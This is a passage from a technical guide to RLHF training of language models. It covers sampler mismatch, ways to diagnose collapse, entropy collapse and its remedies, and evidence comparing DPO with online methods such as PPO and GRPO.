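| On-policy training, for comparison | 46.5% | 46.5% |

With the quantized sampler, the numerical gap stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout training. Over long responses it added up to 8.9 nats, a sequence ratio of about 7,300, but with score centering any remaining bias was no larger than ordinary gradient noise. A large sequence ratio therefore doesn't by itself show that the update is wrong.

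The gap from staleness grew roughly a hundredfold. Each biased update moved the policy further from the sampler, which increased the bias in the next update. Truncated weights controlled this feedback loop only for a while. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they failed at step 11, once the ESS fell below one half, and final accuracy was 0.5%.

Their combined method, the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), clips the staleness ratio, uses centering to correct the engine mismatch, and sends new weights to the sampler when the effective sample size (ESS) drops below one half. It reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training. Each run needed only one extra weight transfer, but two of three runs collapsed without it.

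PPO reached 0% with the stale sampler when its clipped ratio used the trainer's probabilities from just before each batch, because that ratio does not measure earlier drift. AReaL takes its reference policy from the same point but multiplies by $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\pi_{\text{behav}}$, so a team that copies its clipping rule also needs this weight.

The constant numerical gap seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but 40 steps may be too few to reach the region where they saw it grow. This could be tested directly by saving checkpoints from a run that later collapses and scoring one fixed set of responses with both engines at each checkpoint. If the gap per token rises on identical text, the weights have become more sensitive to rounding. A second experiment could pair each engine, exact and ordinary, with both a constant and a decaying learning rate, using the same model and data. If training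 collapses with the exact engine at a constant rate, mismatch is not necessary for the failure.

### What applies to learned rewards

Of the experiments described here, only Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarization and chatbot runs used learned rewards. The VeXact, *Beyond Precision*, CIS and DLC experiments all used math or puzzles with verifiable rewards. The summarization and chatbot results support training one step behind in RLHF, but not the delays of eight or more steps common in reasoning work.

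Engine mismatch should still occur in RLHF, because it arises before anything scores the response. The mismatch accumulates less over short answers, but it can also distort the KL penalty. If the code takes the policy's log-probability from the generation engine and the reference's from the trainer, the numerical gap between the two engines counts as drift from the reference. A gap of 8.9 nats would lower the reward by 0.45 points at $\beta=0.05$, even if the policy were still identical to the reference. The trainer should compute both log-probabilities, and the generation engine's value should be used only for the importance weights.

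## Diagnosing instability and collapse

An RLHF run can go wrong because optimization becomes unstable or because the optimizer successfully maximizes a faulty reward. In the first case, the reward falls and the text usually degenerates. Smaller steps, fresher samples or a better-trained critic may fix this. In the second case, the score keeps rising while quality falls, and a better optimizer only reaches the bad result faster. A faulty reward can also produce degenerate text, as in Huang and colleagues' over-optimized 1-billion-parameter runs.

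### What to log

In Verma's small-budget runs with verifiable rewards, most failures showed on other curves 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly dropped. A faulty learned reward may never drop, even when the run is failing.

| Measure | Healthy run | What a change can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model score, without the KL charge | Rises, then levels off | A fall suggests a broken optimizer. A rise can mean better text or exploitation. |
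| Spread of scores among responses to one prompt | Stays above the reward model's typical error | Near zero, the updates have no useful signal. |
| KL from the SFT model | Grows gradually | A jump suggests oversized updates or a newly found exploit. |
| Entropy | Changes early, then steadies | Near zero, the policy keeps sampling the same text. A steep rise means the text is becoming random. |
| Response length and share cut off at the limit | Settle after an early change | Steady growth suggests that the reward or the loss favors length. Rapid shrinking suggests a bad critic. |
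| Share of clipped tokens | Above zero but well below half | Zero after several gradient steps suggests a bug. Above half, the policy is changing too fast. |
| Gradient norm, before any clipping | Steady or falling | Growth suggests noisier gradients. |
| Value error | Falls | If it doesn't fall, the critic isn't learning. |
| Importance ratios | Near 1 on the first gradient step | Extreme values suggest stale samples or engine mismatch. |
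| Win rate from an outside judge | Rises | A fall while reward rises means the reward is faulty. |

The limits for clipped tokens come from Lambert's checklist. The entry on gradient norms is based partly on math runs by Zhang and colleagues, in which the norm grew even though the true gradient should shrink as a model fits its data. Those runs collapsed at about the same point with a quarter of the data, so the number of epochs would not have predicted the collapse.

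The critic's squared error can fall simply because returns vary less. Explained variance corrects for this:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G_t-V(s_t))}{\mathrm{Var}(G_t)}.$$

A perfect critic gets 1, one that always predicts the same number gets 0, and one that adds error gets a negative value.

Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or KL passes 0.5. These limits are poor defaults for RLHF, where Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 6 to 10 nats per response. Curves from an earlier successful run on the same task give better limits. A person, or a model that took no part in training the reward model, should judge each checkpoint's outputs. With 400 comparisons per checkpoint, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 points.

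### Collapse and constraint in *Secrets of RLHF*

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) described a collapse under a learned reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with a plain version of PPO. The losses converged and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses correspondingly better, so the collapse could not be detected from the reward.

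Three measures revealed the collapse. KL divergence from the SFT model rose, responses became uniformly longer, and their perplexity fell. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means that the policy assigns high probability to the tokens it generates. The policy had converged on a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Length and perplexity also shifted early in the stable runs, so a shift is a warning only if it continues.

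The team then tested constraints separately. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation didn't help. Normalizing and clipping them steadied training for a while, but the warning measures kept climbing. Only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying uncertain, gave lasting stability. The two are related:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)].$$

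The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, $\beta H(\pi)$, plus a term that favors text that is likely under the reference model. Without that second term, an entropy bonus also rewards random nonsense. Zheng and colleagues found the entropy bonus very sensitive to its settings and recommended the KL penalty instead.

The study's final recipe, PPO-max, combines the KL penalty with normalized and clipped rewards, critic pretraining, gradient clipping, value-loss clipping, a small sample buffer and some training on pretraining text. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, people preferred the PPO-max model in 62% of comparisons and the SFT model in 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. InstructGPT already had a KL penalty, so the study is most useful as evidence of how much stability depends on that penalty. The team aimed for stability and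 did not try to maximize final quality.

### How entropy collapses

The entropy of the next-token distribution in state $s$ is

$$H(s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

It is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. Logs usually show the average over sampled positions. If an update changes each token's logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$, then

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\,\Delta z_a\big).$$

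Entropy falls when an update favors tokens that are already likely. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50 nats. Raising the likely token's logit by 0.5 lowers the entropy to 0.39, while raising the unlikely token's logit by the same amount increases the entropy to 0.60.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. Collapse then proceeds as follows:

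1. A capable starting model already favors good tokens, so likely tokens receive most of the positive advantages.
2. The update makes them likelier, and entropy falls.
3. The next batch contains fewer unusual tokens, so better alternatives have fewer chances to earn a reward.
4. Clipping at 1.2 stops a token at 0.01 from gaining beyond about 0.012, but allows one at 0.80 to reach 0.96.
5. Responses to a prompt become nearly identical, their rewards converge, and learning stalls.

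Across their runs, all with verifiable rewards, Cui and colleagues fitted the relation

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

between entropy and test performance. With invented constants $a=0.4$ and $b=0.9$, a policy with entropy 0.5 scores 0.24. At entropy 0.1 it scores 0.46, and at zero it reaches the predicted ceiling, $b-a=0.5$. A June 2025 summary of *The Entropy Mechanism* reports that after 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and performance had made 76% of its eventual gain.

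The fit covers runs without entropy control. It doesn't prove that policies must lose entropy to improve, since entropy would also fall as performance rose if a policy simply put more probability on correct answers.

### Remedies for entropy collapse

All the experiments on remedies in this part used verifiable rewards. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) prevented collapse by raising the upper clipping limit to 1.28. Lowering the lower limit to 0.72, which allows probabilities to fall further, made collapse worse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that clipping shifts entropy even when rewards are random, so part of the decline in entropy may not result from learning.

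Cui and colleagues' own remedies target the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov drops the gradient of some of them, and KL-Cov gives them a KL penalty. verl's *Recipe* (2025) lists the average scores on seven math benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Higher upper clip limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

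The later paper *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy change rests on an unreasonable assumption, and cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature only delays collapse. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) proposes rescaling the updates that raise and lower entropy so that they balance. Jin and colleagues trace collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and reduce those tokens' weight. They also found that extra gradient steps per batch speed up any rise or fall in entropy already under way, so taking fewer steps is easy to try.

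### Whether low entropy is harmful

Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its initial level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and passed that of the run without the bonus, so accuracy can improve without a loss of entropy. Across training, the correlation between entropy and average score was −0.89 on a coding benchmark and 0.63 on an instruction-following one, so entropy alone doesn't reliably indicate performance.

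Low entropy isn't always damaging either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of a set of 500 math problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately minimized entropy for ten steps on a single unlabeled example and reported gains comparable to those from reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. Such a short intervention may sharpen what a model already knows without showing that low entropy is safe in a long training run.

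*SCOPE-RL* (2025) finds the best results at an intermediate level. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that remedies can go too far and cause an "entropy explosion", in which randomness overwhelms the learning signal.

The learned reward and the KL penalty together determine the optimal policy's entropy. In the earlier three-response example, the reference policy's entropy is 0.75, while the optimal policy's is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 0.42 at $\beta=0.5$. A fall in entropy is a problem only if the policy stops finding better responses or if users need more variety than it offers.

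### Length and diversity

Responses can grow longer because of the reward or because of how the code averages the loss. Verma attributes the growth to weighting every token equally and recommends averaging within each response first, but Dr. GRPO's developers blamed that averaging for long wrong answers. Plotting length separately for responses with positive and negative advantages helps distinguish the possible causes. If only those with negative advantages grow, averaging within responses is the likelier cause. If longer responses to the same prompt consistently score higher, the reward model is the first thing to check.

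Jin and colleagues found that diversity closely followed entropy during math training, and that collapse also narrowed the gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect responses, which makes the policy's confidence a less reliable sign of correctness. In chat, token entropy can stay high while diversity falls, because a policy could vary its wording while always giving the same advice. A direct way to measure diversity is to sample 16 responses to each of 100 fixed prompts at every checkpoint and count how many make different points.

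### Groups with equal rewards

GRPO and RLOO get no learning signal from a group of $G$ responses that all receive the same reward. If the reward is pass-or-fail and each response passes with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight responses, that is 0.8% at $p=0.5$ and 66% at $p=0.95$. Lambert warns that dividing by the group's zero standard deviation can also produce invalid numbers, which is why implementations add a small constant to the divisor.

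Learned scores rarely tie, but reward clipping and a fixed score for unfinished responses can create ties. In a math run from *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% accuracy to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses had reached the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every response failed, so most updates had no learning signal and the run never recovered. RLHF could fail the same way if every truncated response gets the same score.

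### Critics and seeds

Zheng and colleagues found that initializing the critic from the SFT model or from the reward model led to similar results on dialogue, but that pretraining the critic made early training steadier. *OpenRLHF* also lists critic pretraining as a precaution. The more severe failures that Yuan and colleagues found occurred on much longer reasoning traces.

One successful run is weak evidence that a setup is stable. If a quarter of runs fail, three seeds will all succeed 42% of the time. After a failure, restarting from the last good checkpoint with a new seed helps identify the cause. A second failure at about the same point suggests a problem in the weights, the settings or the reward. If the new run succeeds, an unlucky batch is a more likely cause, and larger batches may help.

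### Three run logs

The numbers in these logs are invented. In the first, PPO trains a chat model.

| Step | Reward | KL (nats) | Length (tokens) | Outside win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 180 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 8 | 230 | 62% |
| 200 | 1.6 | 21 | 370 | 57% |
| 300 | 2.1 | 43 | 520 | 44% |

The optimizer is working, but the reward is faulty and probably favors length. Adding a redundant paragraph to 100 responses from step 100 and rescoring them would test this. If the scores rise but people prefer the originals, the diagnosis is right. The first fix is to return to step 100 and retrain the reward model on new comparisons between short and long answers.

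The second log is also from PPO. Its advantages are averages before whitening.

| Step | Reward | Length (tokens) | Explained variance | Advantage, first 20 tokens | Advantage, last 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 180 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 120 | −0.4 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 100 | −0.6 | 60 | −0.4 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The critic predicts returns less accurately than a constant would and credits early tokens regardless of their content, so the policy learns to write shorter responses. One way to test this is to pretrain the critic on the SFT policy's responses for 100 steps. Explained variance should become positive, and the gap between early and late advantages should close. The first fix is to restart from the SFT model with that pretrained critic. If the reward still falls, the next fix is to lower the policy's learning rate.

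In the third log, GRPO trains a model to write 60-token summaries, with eight responses per prompt and a learned reward.

| Step | Reward | Spread within groups | Entropy per token | Distinct responses out of 8 | Outside win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 8 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 8 | 61% |
| 200 | 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3 | 62% |
| 300 | 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 61% |

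The win rate has held, so over-optimization is unlikely. Entropy has collapsed, so the policy's sampled responses are nearly identical and leave it almost nothing to compare. To test whether learning stopped too early, one can draw 64 responses per prompt from the step-100 checkpoint, pick the highest-scoring one, and have the outside judge compare it with the final policy's response. If the two are equally good, the run has finished. If the judge prefers the older checkpoint's response, there was more to learn, and the first fix is to resume from step 100 with $\beta$ doubled, since Zheng and colleagues' results support a KL penalty with learned rewards.

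### Symptoms, checks and remedies

An asterisk marks a remedy whose experimental support here comes only from verifiable rewards.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, outside win rate falls | Faulty reward | Ask people to compare early and late checkpoints | Return to the best checkpoint and refresh the reward model |
| Reward drops suddenly while gradient norm and clipping jump | Updates too large | Replay from the last good checkpoint at a lower learning rate | Keep the lower rate* or take fewer gradient steps per batch |
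| Reward falls from the start and responses shrink | Untrained critic | Plot advantage against token position | Pretrain the critic |
| Extreme ratios on the first gradient step | Stale samples or engine mismatch | Score the same text with both engines at the same weights | Send new weights more often, or truncate importance weights* |
| Entropy near zero, progress stalled | Entropy collapse | Compare with the best samples from an earlier checkpoint | Strengthen the KL penalty, then raise the upper clip limit* |
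| Entropy climbs and text becomes incoherent | Entropy bonus or upper clip limit too high | Replay without the change | Reduce the bonus or the limit* |
| Many groups have equal rewards but different responses | Prompts too easy or hard, clipped scores, or truncation | Count the ties from each cause | Replace the prompts*, widen the score bounds or fix the truncation |
| Responses grow without a better win rate at equal length | Reward model or loss averaging favors length | Correlate score with length within each prompt | Collect new comparisons or change the averaging* |
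| KL keeps rising despite a large $\beta$ | Penalty has the wrong gradient | Set the reward to zero and see whether KL falls | Put $k_1$ in the reward |
| Seeds give very different results | Noisy gradients or an exploitable reward | Compare outside win rates across seeds | Use larger batches if the optimizer broke, or a better reward model if reward rose |

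## Choosing between online RL and simpler methods

DPO needs no reward model, critic or sampling during training. For 7-billion-parameter models, it needs about 126 GB of memory for the policy and the reference, compared with 252 GB for PPO, based on the earlier estimates. DPO also does about two-fifths as much arithmetic per response token as PPO and avoids slow token-by-token generation.

DPO differs from PPO in its data and its loss. It learns from a fixed set of responses (offline training), while PPO learns from responses the current policy has just generated (online training). DPO minimizes a classification loss, while PPO follows a policy gradient. Many comparisons change both at once, so when PPO does better, it is unclear which difference mattered.

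### Deriving the DPO loss

The closed-form optimum gives the best policy for any reward. DPO turns the formula around to find the reward for which a given policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the incomputable term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

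$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Suppose training has raised the preferred response's log-probability from −40 to −38 and lowered the rejected one's from −45 to −48. The log ratios are 2 and −3, so at $\beta=0.1$ the implied reward gap is 0.5. The policy therefore predicts the labeler's choice with probability 0.62, and the loss is 0.47.

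Log ratios of −10 and −15 would give the same loss, even though the preferred response would then be about 22,000 times less likely than before. The lost probability must go to other responses, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. The reference policy splits its probability equally between two responses and never produces a third, and the data contains only one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes the DPO loss.

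PPO can't reach that policy because its KL penalty would be infinite. Real reference models give every response some probability, however, so the penalty is finite in practice, and a reward model may also overrate a response unlike any in its training data. PPO therefore protects only partially against such responses. During training, it samples them and applies the KL penalty to them, whereas DPO never generates them.

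### What fresh samples add

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss to isolate the effect of sampling. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that moves the difference between the two log ratios toward a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. The offline version trained on a fixed preference dataset. The online version trained on pairs of responses sampled from the current policy, and a preference model trained on that same dataset chose the better response in each pair. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model labeled the dataset and judged the final policies, which had 770 million parameters.

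The team repeated this on four datasets: summarization, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations. They compared win rates at equal KL from the SFT model. Online training generally did better at a given KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summaries and helpful dialogue. Both online and offline training eventually over-optimized. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gaps, since the team varied the offline settings widely and kept one fixed setting online.

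Changing the offline data ruled out some simple explanations.

| Offline training pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Every pair from the online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Both responses from the final online policy | Win rate stayed low |
| One response from an early online policy, one from the final one | No clear benefit |
| One response from the SFT model, one from an early online policy | Clearly better than the two sets above without SFT responses |

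Training on the saved pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, so shuffling them kept the data's coverage and removed only the match between each pair and the policy learning from it. Light shuffling did no harm, so the match can be approximate. High-quality data isn't enough either, because training on the final policy's responses gave poor results. Pairs helped most when at least one response came from the policy that training started with.

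Offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs correctly 60–70% of the time. Online policies did so less than half the time but still wrote better responses. A DPO policy's ranking accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of the quality of its responses. The gap between online and offline policies narrowed only slowly as policy size increased, up to 11 billion parameters.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how up to date the model generating the training responses needs to be. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 user prompts. For each prompt, the responses scored highest and lowest by Athene-RM-8B, a public 8-billion-parameter reward model, formed a DPO pair. In offline DPO, every response came from the starting model. Semi-online DPO copied the current weights to the generation engine every few steps, and online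 DPO did so at every step.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates. The published table lists the GPT-4o scores for AlpacaEval under an Arena-Hard heading. This appears to be a mistake, because their error margins and a later table in the paper show that they are AlpacaEval results.

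Offline DPO trained on pairs sampled from its own starting policy and labeled by the same reward model, so neither a mismatched dataset nor a weaker judge explains why it did worse. Updating the generator every 10 steps closed nearly all of the gap on AlpacaEval but only about 40% on Arena-Hard. Updating every 100 steps was too unstable for chat, but it worked as well as online DPO on math with a verifiable reward. Accuracy on a 500-problem math test was 58.9% with updates every 100 steps, 58.7% online and 53.7% offline.

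The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Lanchantin and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from each run rather than checkpoints at equal KL. Responses also grew longer during online chat training because the reward model favored length. The team adjusted for length when choosing checkpoints, and AlpacaEval adjusts for it too, but neither correction covers other ways of exploiting the reward model.

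### Whether a policy gradient adds more

Lanchantin and colleagues compared GRPO with online DPO, using the same reward model and equally fresh samples for both. GRPO scored lower on AlpacaEval with both judges. On Arena-Hard, it scored higher with GPT-4o as judge and lower with GPT-4-1106, and on math the two methods were within the margin of error. The policy gradient had no consistent advantage when both methods used fresh samples. GRPO as the team defines it subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the spread, so it is close to RLOO. The comparison does not cover PPO with a critic.

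Xu and colleagues tested PPO with a critic, using Llama 2 7B on the HH dialogue data. They compared it with offline DPO and with iterative DPO, which samples new responses in each round and has a learned reward model label them. A separate reward model scored the results at 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO in 42% of comparisons and DPO in 30%. When PPO was compared with iterative DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO in 36% and iterative DPO in 28%. Sampling new responses therefore closed about 63% of the gap in reward scores between DPO and PPO. Iterative DPO still used older samples than PPO, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

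Their safety experiment shows a clearer difference. After four rounds, iterative DPO gave safe responses 99.9% of the time and PPO 99.5%, but PPO's responses were much more helpful. On a reward model's helpfulness scale, PPO scored 1.69 points above a published baseline model and iterative DPO scored 2.96 points below it.

Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter code model with test cases as a verifiable reward. It solved 38.6% of introductory problems before this training, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. This comparison is weaker evidence for the policy gradient because the DPO pairs used a solution from the dataset when all of the model's samples failed. PPO solved only 18.0% before they normalized the advantages, enlarged the batch and updated the reference policy during training. Those changes added 26 points, far more than the 10-point gap between the two algorithms.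 PPO lost to DPO on dialogue in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, probably also because PPO was badly tuned.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared how much the choice of algorithm matters with how much other factors do. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, whose average score on 11 benchmarks was 56.8 before preference training.

| Change | Average score |
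|---|---|
| From the worst to the best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| From DPO to PPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| From DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 to 62.2 |
| From a 13- to a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with PPO | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Adding math and code prompts, with the larger reward model | 62.8 to 62.4 |

The two worst datasets came from Chatbot Arena and mostly hurt safety. Even without them, the range across datasets is nearly five points, about seven times the average effect of the choice of algorithm. The best data were AI-labeled, with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

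Choosing a larger reward model mattered about as much as choosing PPO. It helped almost entirely on school math, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. A reward model trained on a broader mixture of data lowered the overall average despite scoring higher on a reward-model benchmark. The evidence therefore supports prioritizing data over the choice of algorithm, but not prioritizing the reward model over the algorithm.

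PPO's advantage also varied by skill. On average, it beat DPO by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but lost by 2.5 on truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues describe DPO as the winner in a follow-up with Llama 3, but PPO scored higher in their results, with 64.9 to DPO's 64.1.

### Explanations for the gap

In theory, RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if data are unlimited, the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy model can represent the optimal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when one of the models is too limited (misspecification).

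| | Reward model can fit the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

If the policy model is too limited to represent the optimal policy, RLHF can still learn the correct reward and then find the best policy available. DPO instead chooses the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may perform worse. Shi and colleagues prove that sampling online doesn't always fix this. If the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, RLHF loses information before policy training starts. DPO avoids this loss because it doesn't train a separate reward model. When both models are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

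A limited policy may be the more common problem, because checking a response is often easier than generating one. A reward model only has to judge finished text, while a DPO policy has to encode, at every token, how well each possible continuation is likely to turn out. Shi and colleagues report that Swamy and colleagues, in a paper separate from their self-play work, attribute the limited-policy case to this generation-verification gap. Tang and colleagues provide some support, since their preference models classified pairs more accurately than policies of the same size.

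Shi and colleagues tested the theory using GPT-2 Large and a known reward, limiting one model at a time. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO won when they restricted the reward model's training. These experiments confirm the theory's logic but don't show how often each case arises in practice. The theory also assumes that RLHF finds the best available policy for its reward, but a badly tuned PPO run will not find it.

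Shi and colleagues also argue that RLHF needs fewer comparisons. If only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, the error of a suitable reward learner falls as $k\log d/n$ with $n$ comparisons, while DPO's falls as $d/n$. With $d=4{,}096$ and 5% of the features relevant, reward learning would need about 40% as many comparisons as DPO, ignoring constants. But that rate requires an estimator that searches for sparse solutions, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do. Their small experiments are more relevant because they used an ordinary reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, it learned the preferences better than DPO did when data were scarce.

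Another possible explanation is coverage. Shi and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues (2024) showing that online methods require less of it. An offline dataset has to include the kinds of responses that the policy may drift toward, while an online method generates those responses and gets them scored. Tang and colleagues' experiment with a shuffled dataset may not contradict this explanation, because the dataset covered the online policy's responses and an offline policy may drift elsewhere. The experiment is stronger evidence against a lack of variety than against a lack of coverage where the offline policy drifts.

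Xu and colleagues showed how much DPO can suffer when the starting model doesn't match the preference data. When DPO started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, the resulting model gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without this extra step.

Tajwar and colleagues (2024) emphasize negative gradients, the updates that make rejected responses less likely. Ivison and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that negative gradients and on-policy samples matter when the best responses are far from what the starting model usually produces. Negative gradients can't fully explain the advantage of online training, because Tang and colleagues still found one on most datasets with a loss that only imitates the better of two responses. With that loss, however, shuffled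 online data worked about as well as online training. Fresh samples may therefore matter most when the loss makes some responses less likely. If the policy no longer writes a response, lowering its probability corrects no current mistake and can still shift probability toward bad responses.

On-policy training might also cause less forgetting, since its updates adjust responses that the policy already gives. Ivison and colleagues' coding scores fit this idea, since DPO lowered them on three of five datasets, in one case from 45.1 to 39.0, and PPO lowered them on none. But PPO also used a different loss and a reward model, so fresh samples may not be the reason. Fresh samples also don't prevent forgetting by themselves. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained with online DPO on chat prompts alone, accuracy on the 500-problem math test fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on math and chat together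 raised it to 57.3% and improved the chat scores, so covering the skills that matter in the training prompts is a more reliable protection.

### When offline training is enough

Offline training is most attractive when every rollout costs money. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated that fifty steps of training a web-research agent with GRPO took 20 to 30 minutes each and used about $350 of paid searches in total. The team instead trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on 33,000 example trajectories, then ran DPO on 21,000 pairs scored by a language model.

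OffSeeker beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent trained with online reinforcement learning, on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three. DPO added only 1.0 to 3.9 points to each score, so most of OffSeeker's ability came from the examples it was trained on before DPO. The two agents also had different training data, so the comparison can't show what online training would have added to OffSeeker. Among other agents, the effect of online training varies. On a Chinese web-browsing benchmark, it raised one 30-billion-parameter agent's score from 28.3 to 44.1 but left a 9-billion-parameter agent's score almost unchanged (15.7 before and 15.1 after). None of these agents used a reward model trained on human preferences.

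Offline training can also be enough when the dataset already contains responses about as good as the policy could learn to write. Tang and colleagues cite Tajwar and colleagues for such cases, where online training brought no clear gain. In their own Chatbot Arena experiment, offline imitation of the preferred responses did about as well as the online version. A poor reward model is another reason to stay offline, since online training would teach the policy to exploit the model's errors. In one experiment in the original DPO paper, DPO beat PPO when the reward model was small and briefly trained, and Shi and colleagues interpret this result as an example.

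### A decision procedure

The following order puts the inexpensive checks first. It assumes a chat or writing task with human comparisons and an SFT model.

1. **Test the reward.** Sample 16 responses per prompt from the SFT model, select the one with the highest score, and have people compare it with an ordinary sample. If they don't prefer it, online training against this reward model is unlikely to help. Run DPO on the human comparisons and put the remaining budget into better data.
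2. **Measure the distance between the data and the policy.** Compare the average log-probability per token that the SFT model gives to the dataset's responses with what it gives to its own samples. If the dataset's responses are much less likely, label new pairs from the SFT model. If there is no budget for labels, fine-tune on the preferred responses before running DPO.
3. **Run offline DPO as a baseline.** Try the best two or three preference datasets before trying another algorithm, since the choice of data has the larger effect. On a small budget, or with rollouts that require paid tools, this may be the final model.
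4. **Refresh the samples if the reward passed the first test.** Semi-online DPO with new weights every five to ten steps is a reasonable start for chat. It needs a reward model and a generation engine but no critic. A team without a usable reward model can instead have people label new pairs for two or three rounds.
5. **Try a policy gradient if the task gives it something extra to use.** RLOO and GRPO learn from the size of reward differences and from every response in a group, while DPO uses only which response in a pair is better. PPO with a critic is worth testing on long responses in which some steps matter much more than others, provided that the team can afford to pretrain the critic and tune the run.

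At each step, people should compare the new model with the previous one on the same prompts, including prompts that test skills the training data doesn't cover. If the difference is within the margin of error, the cheaper method is the better choice.
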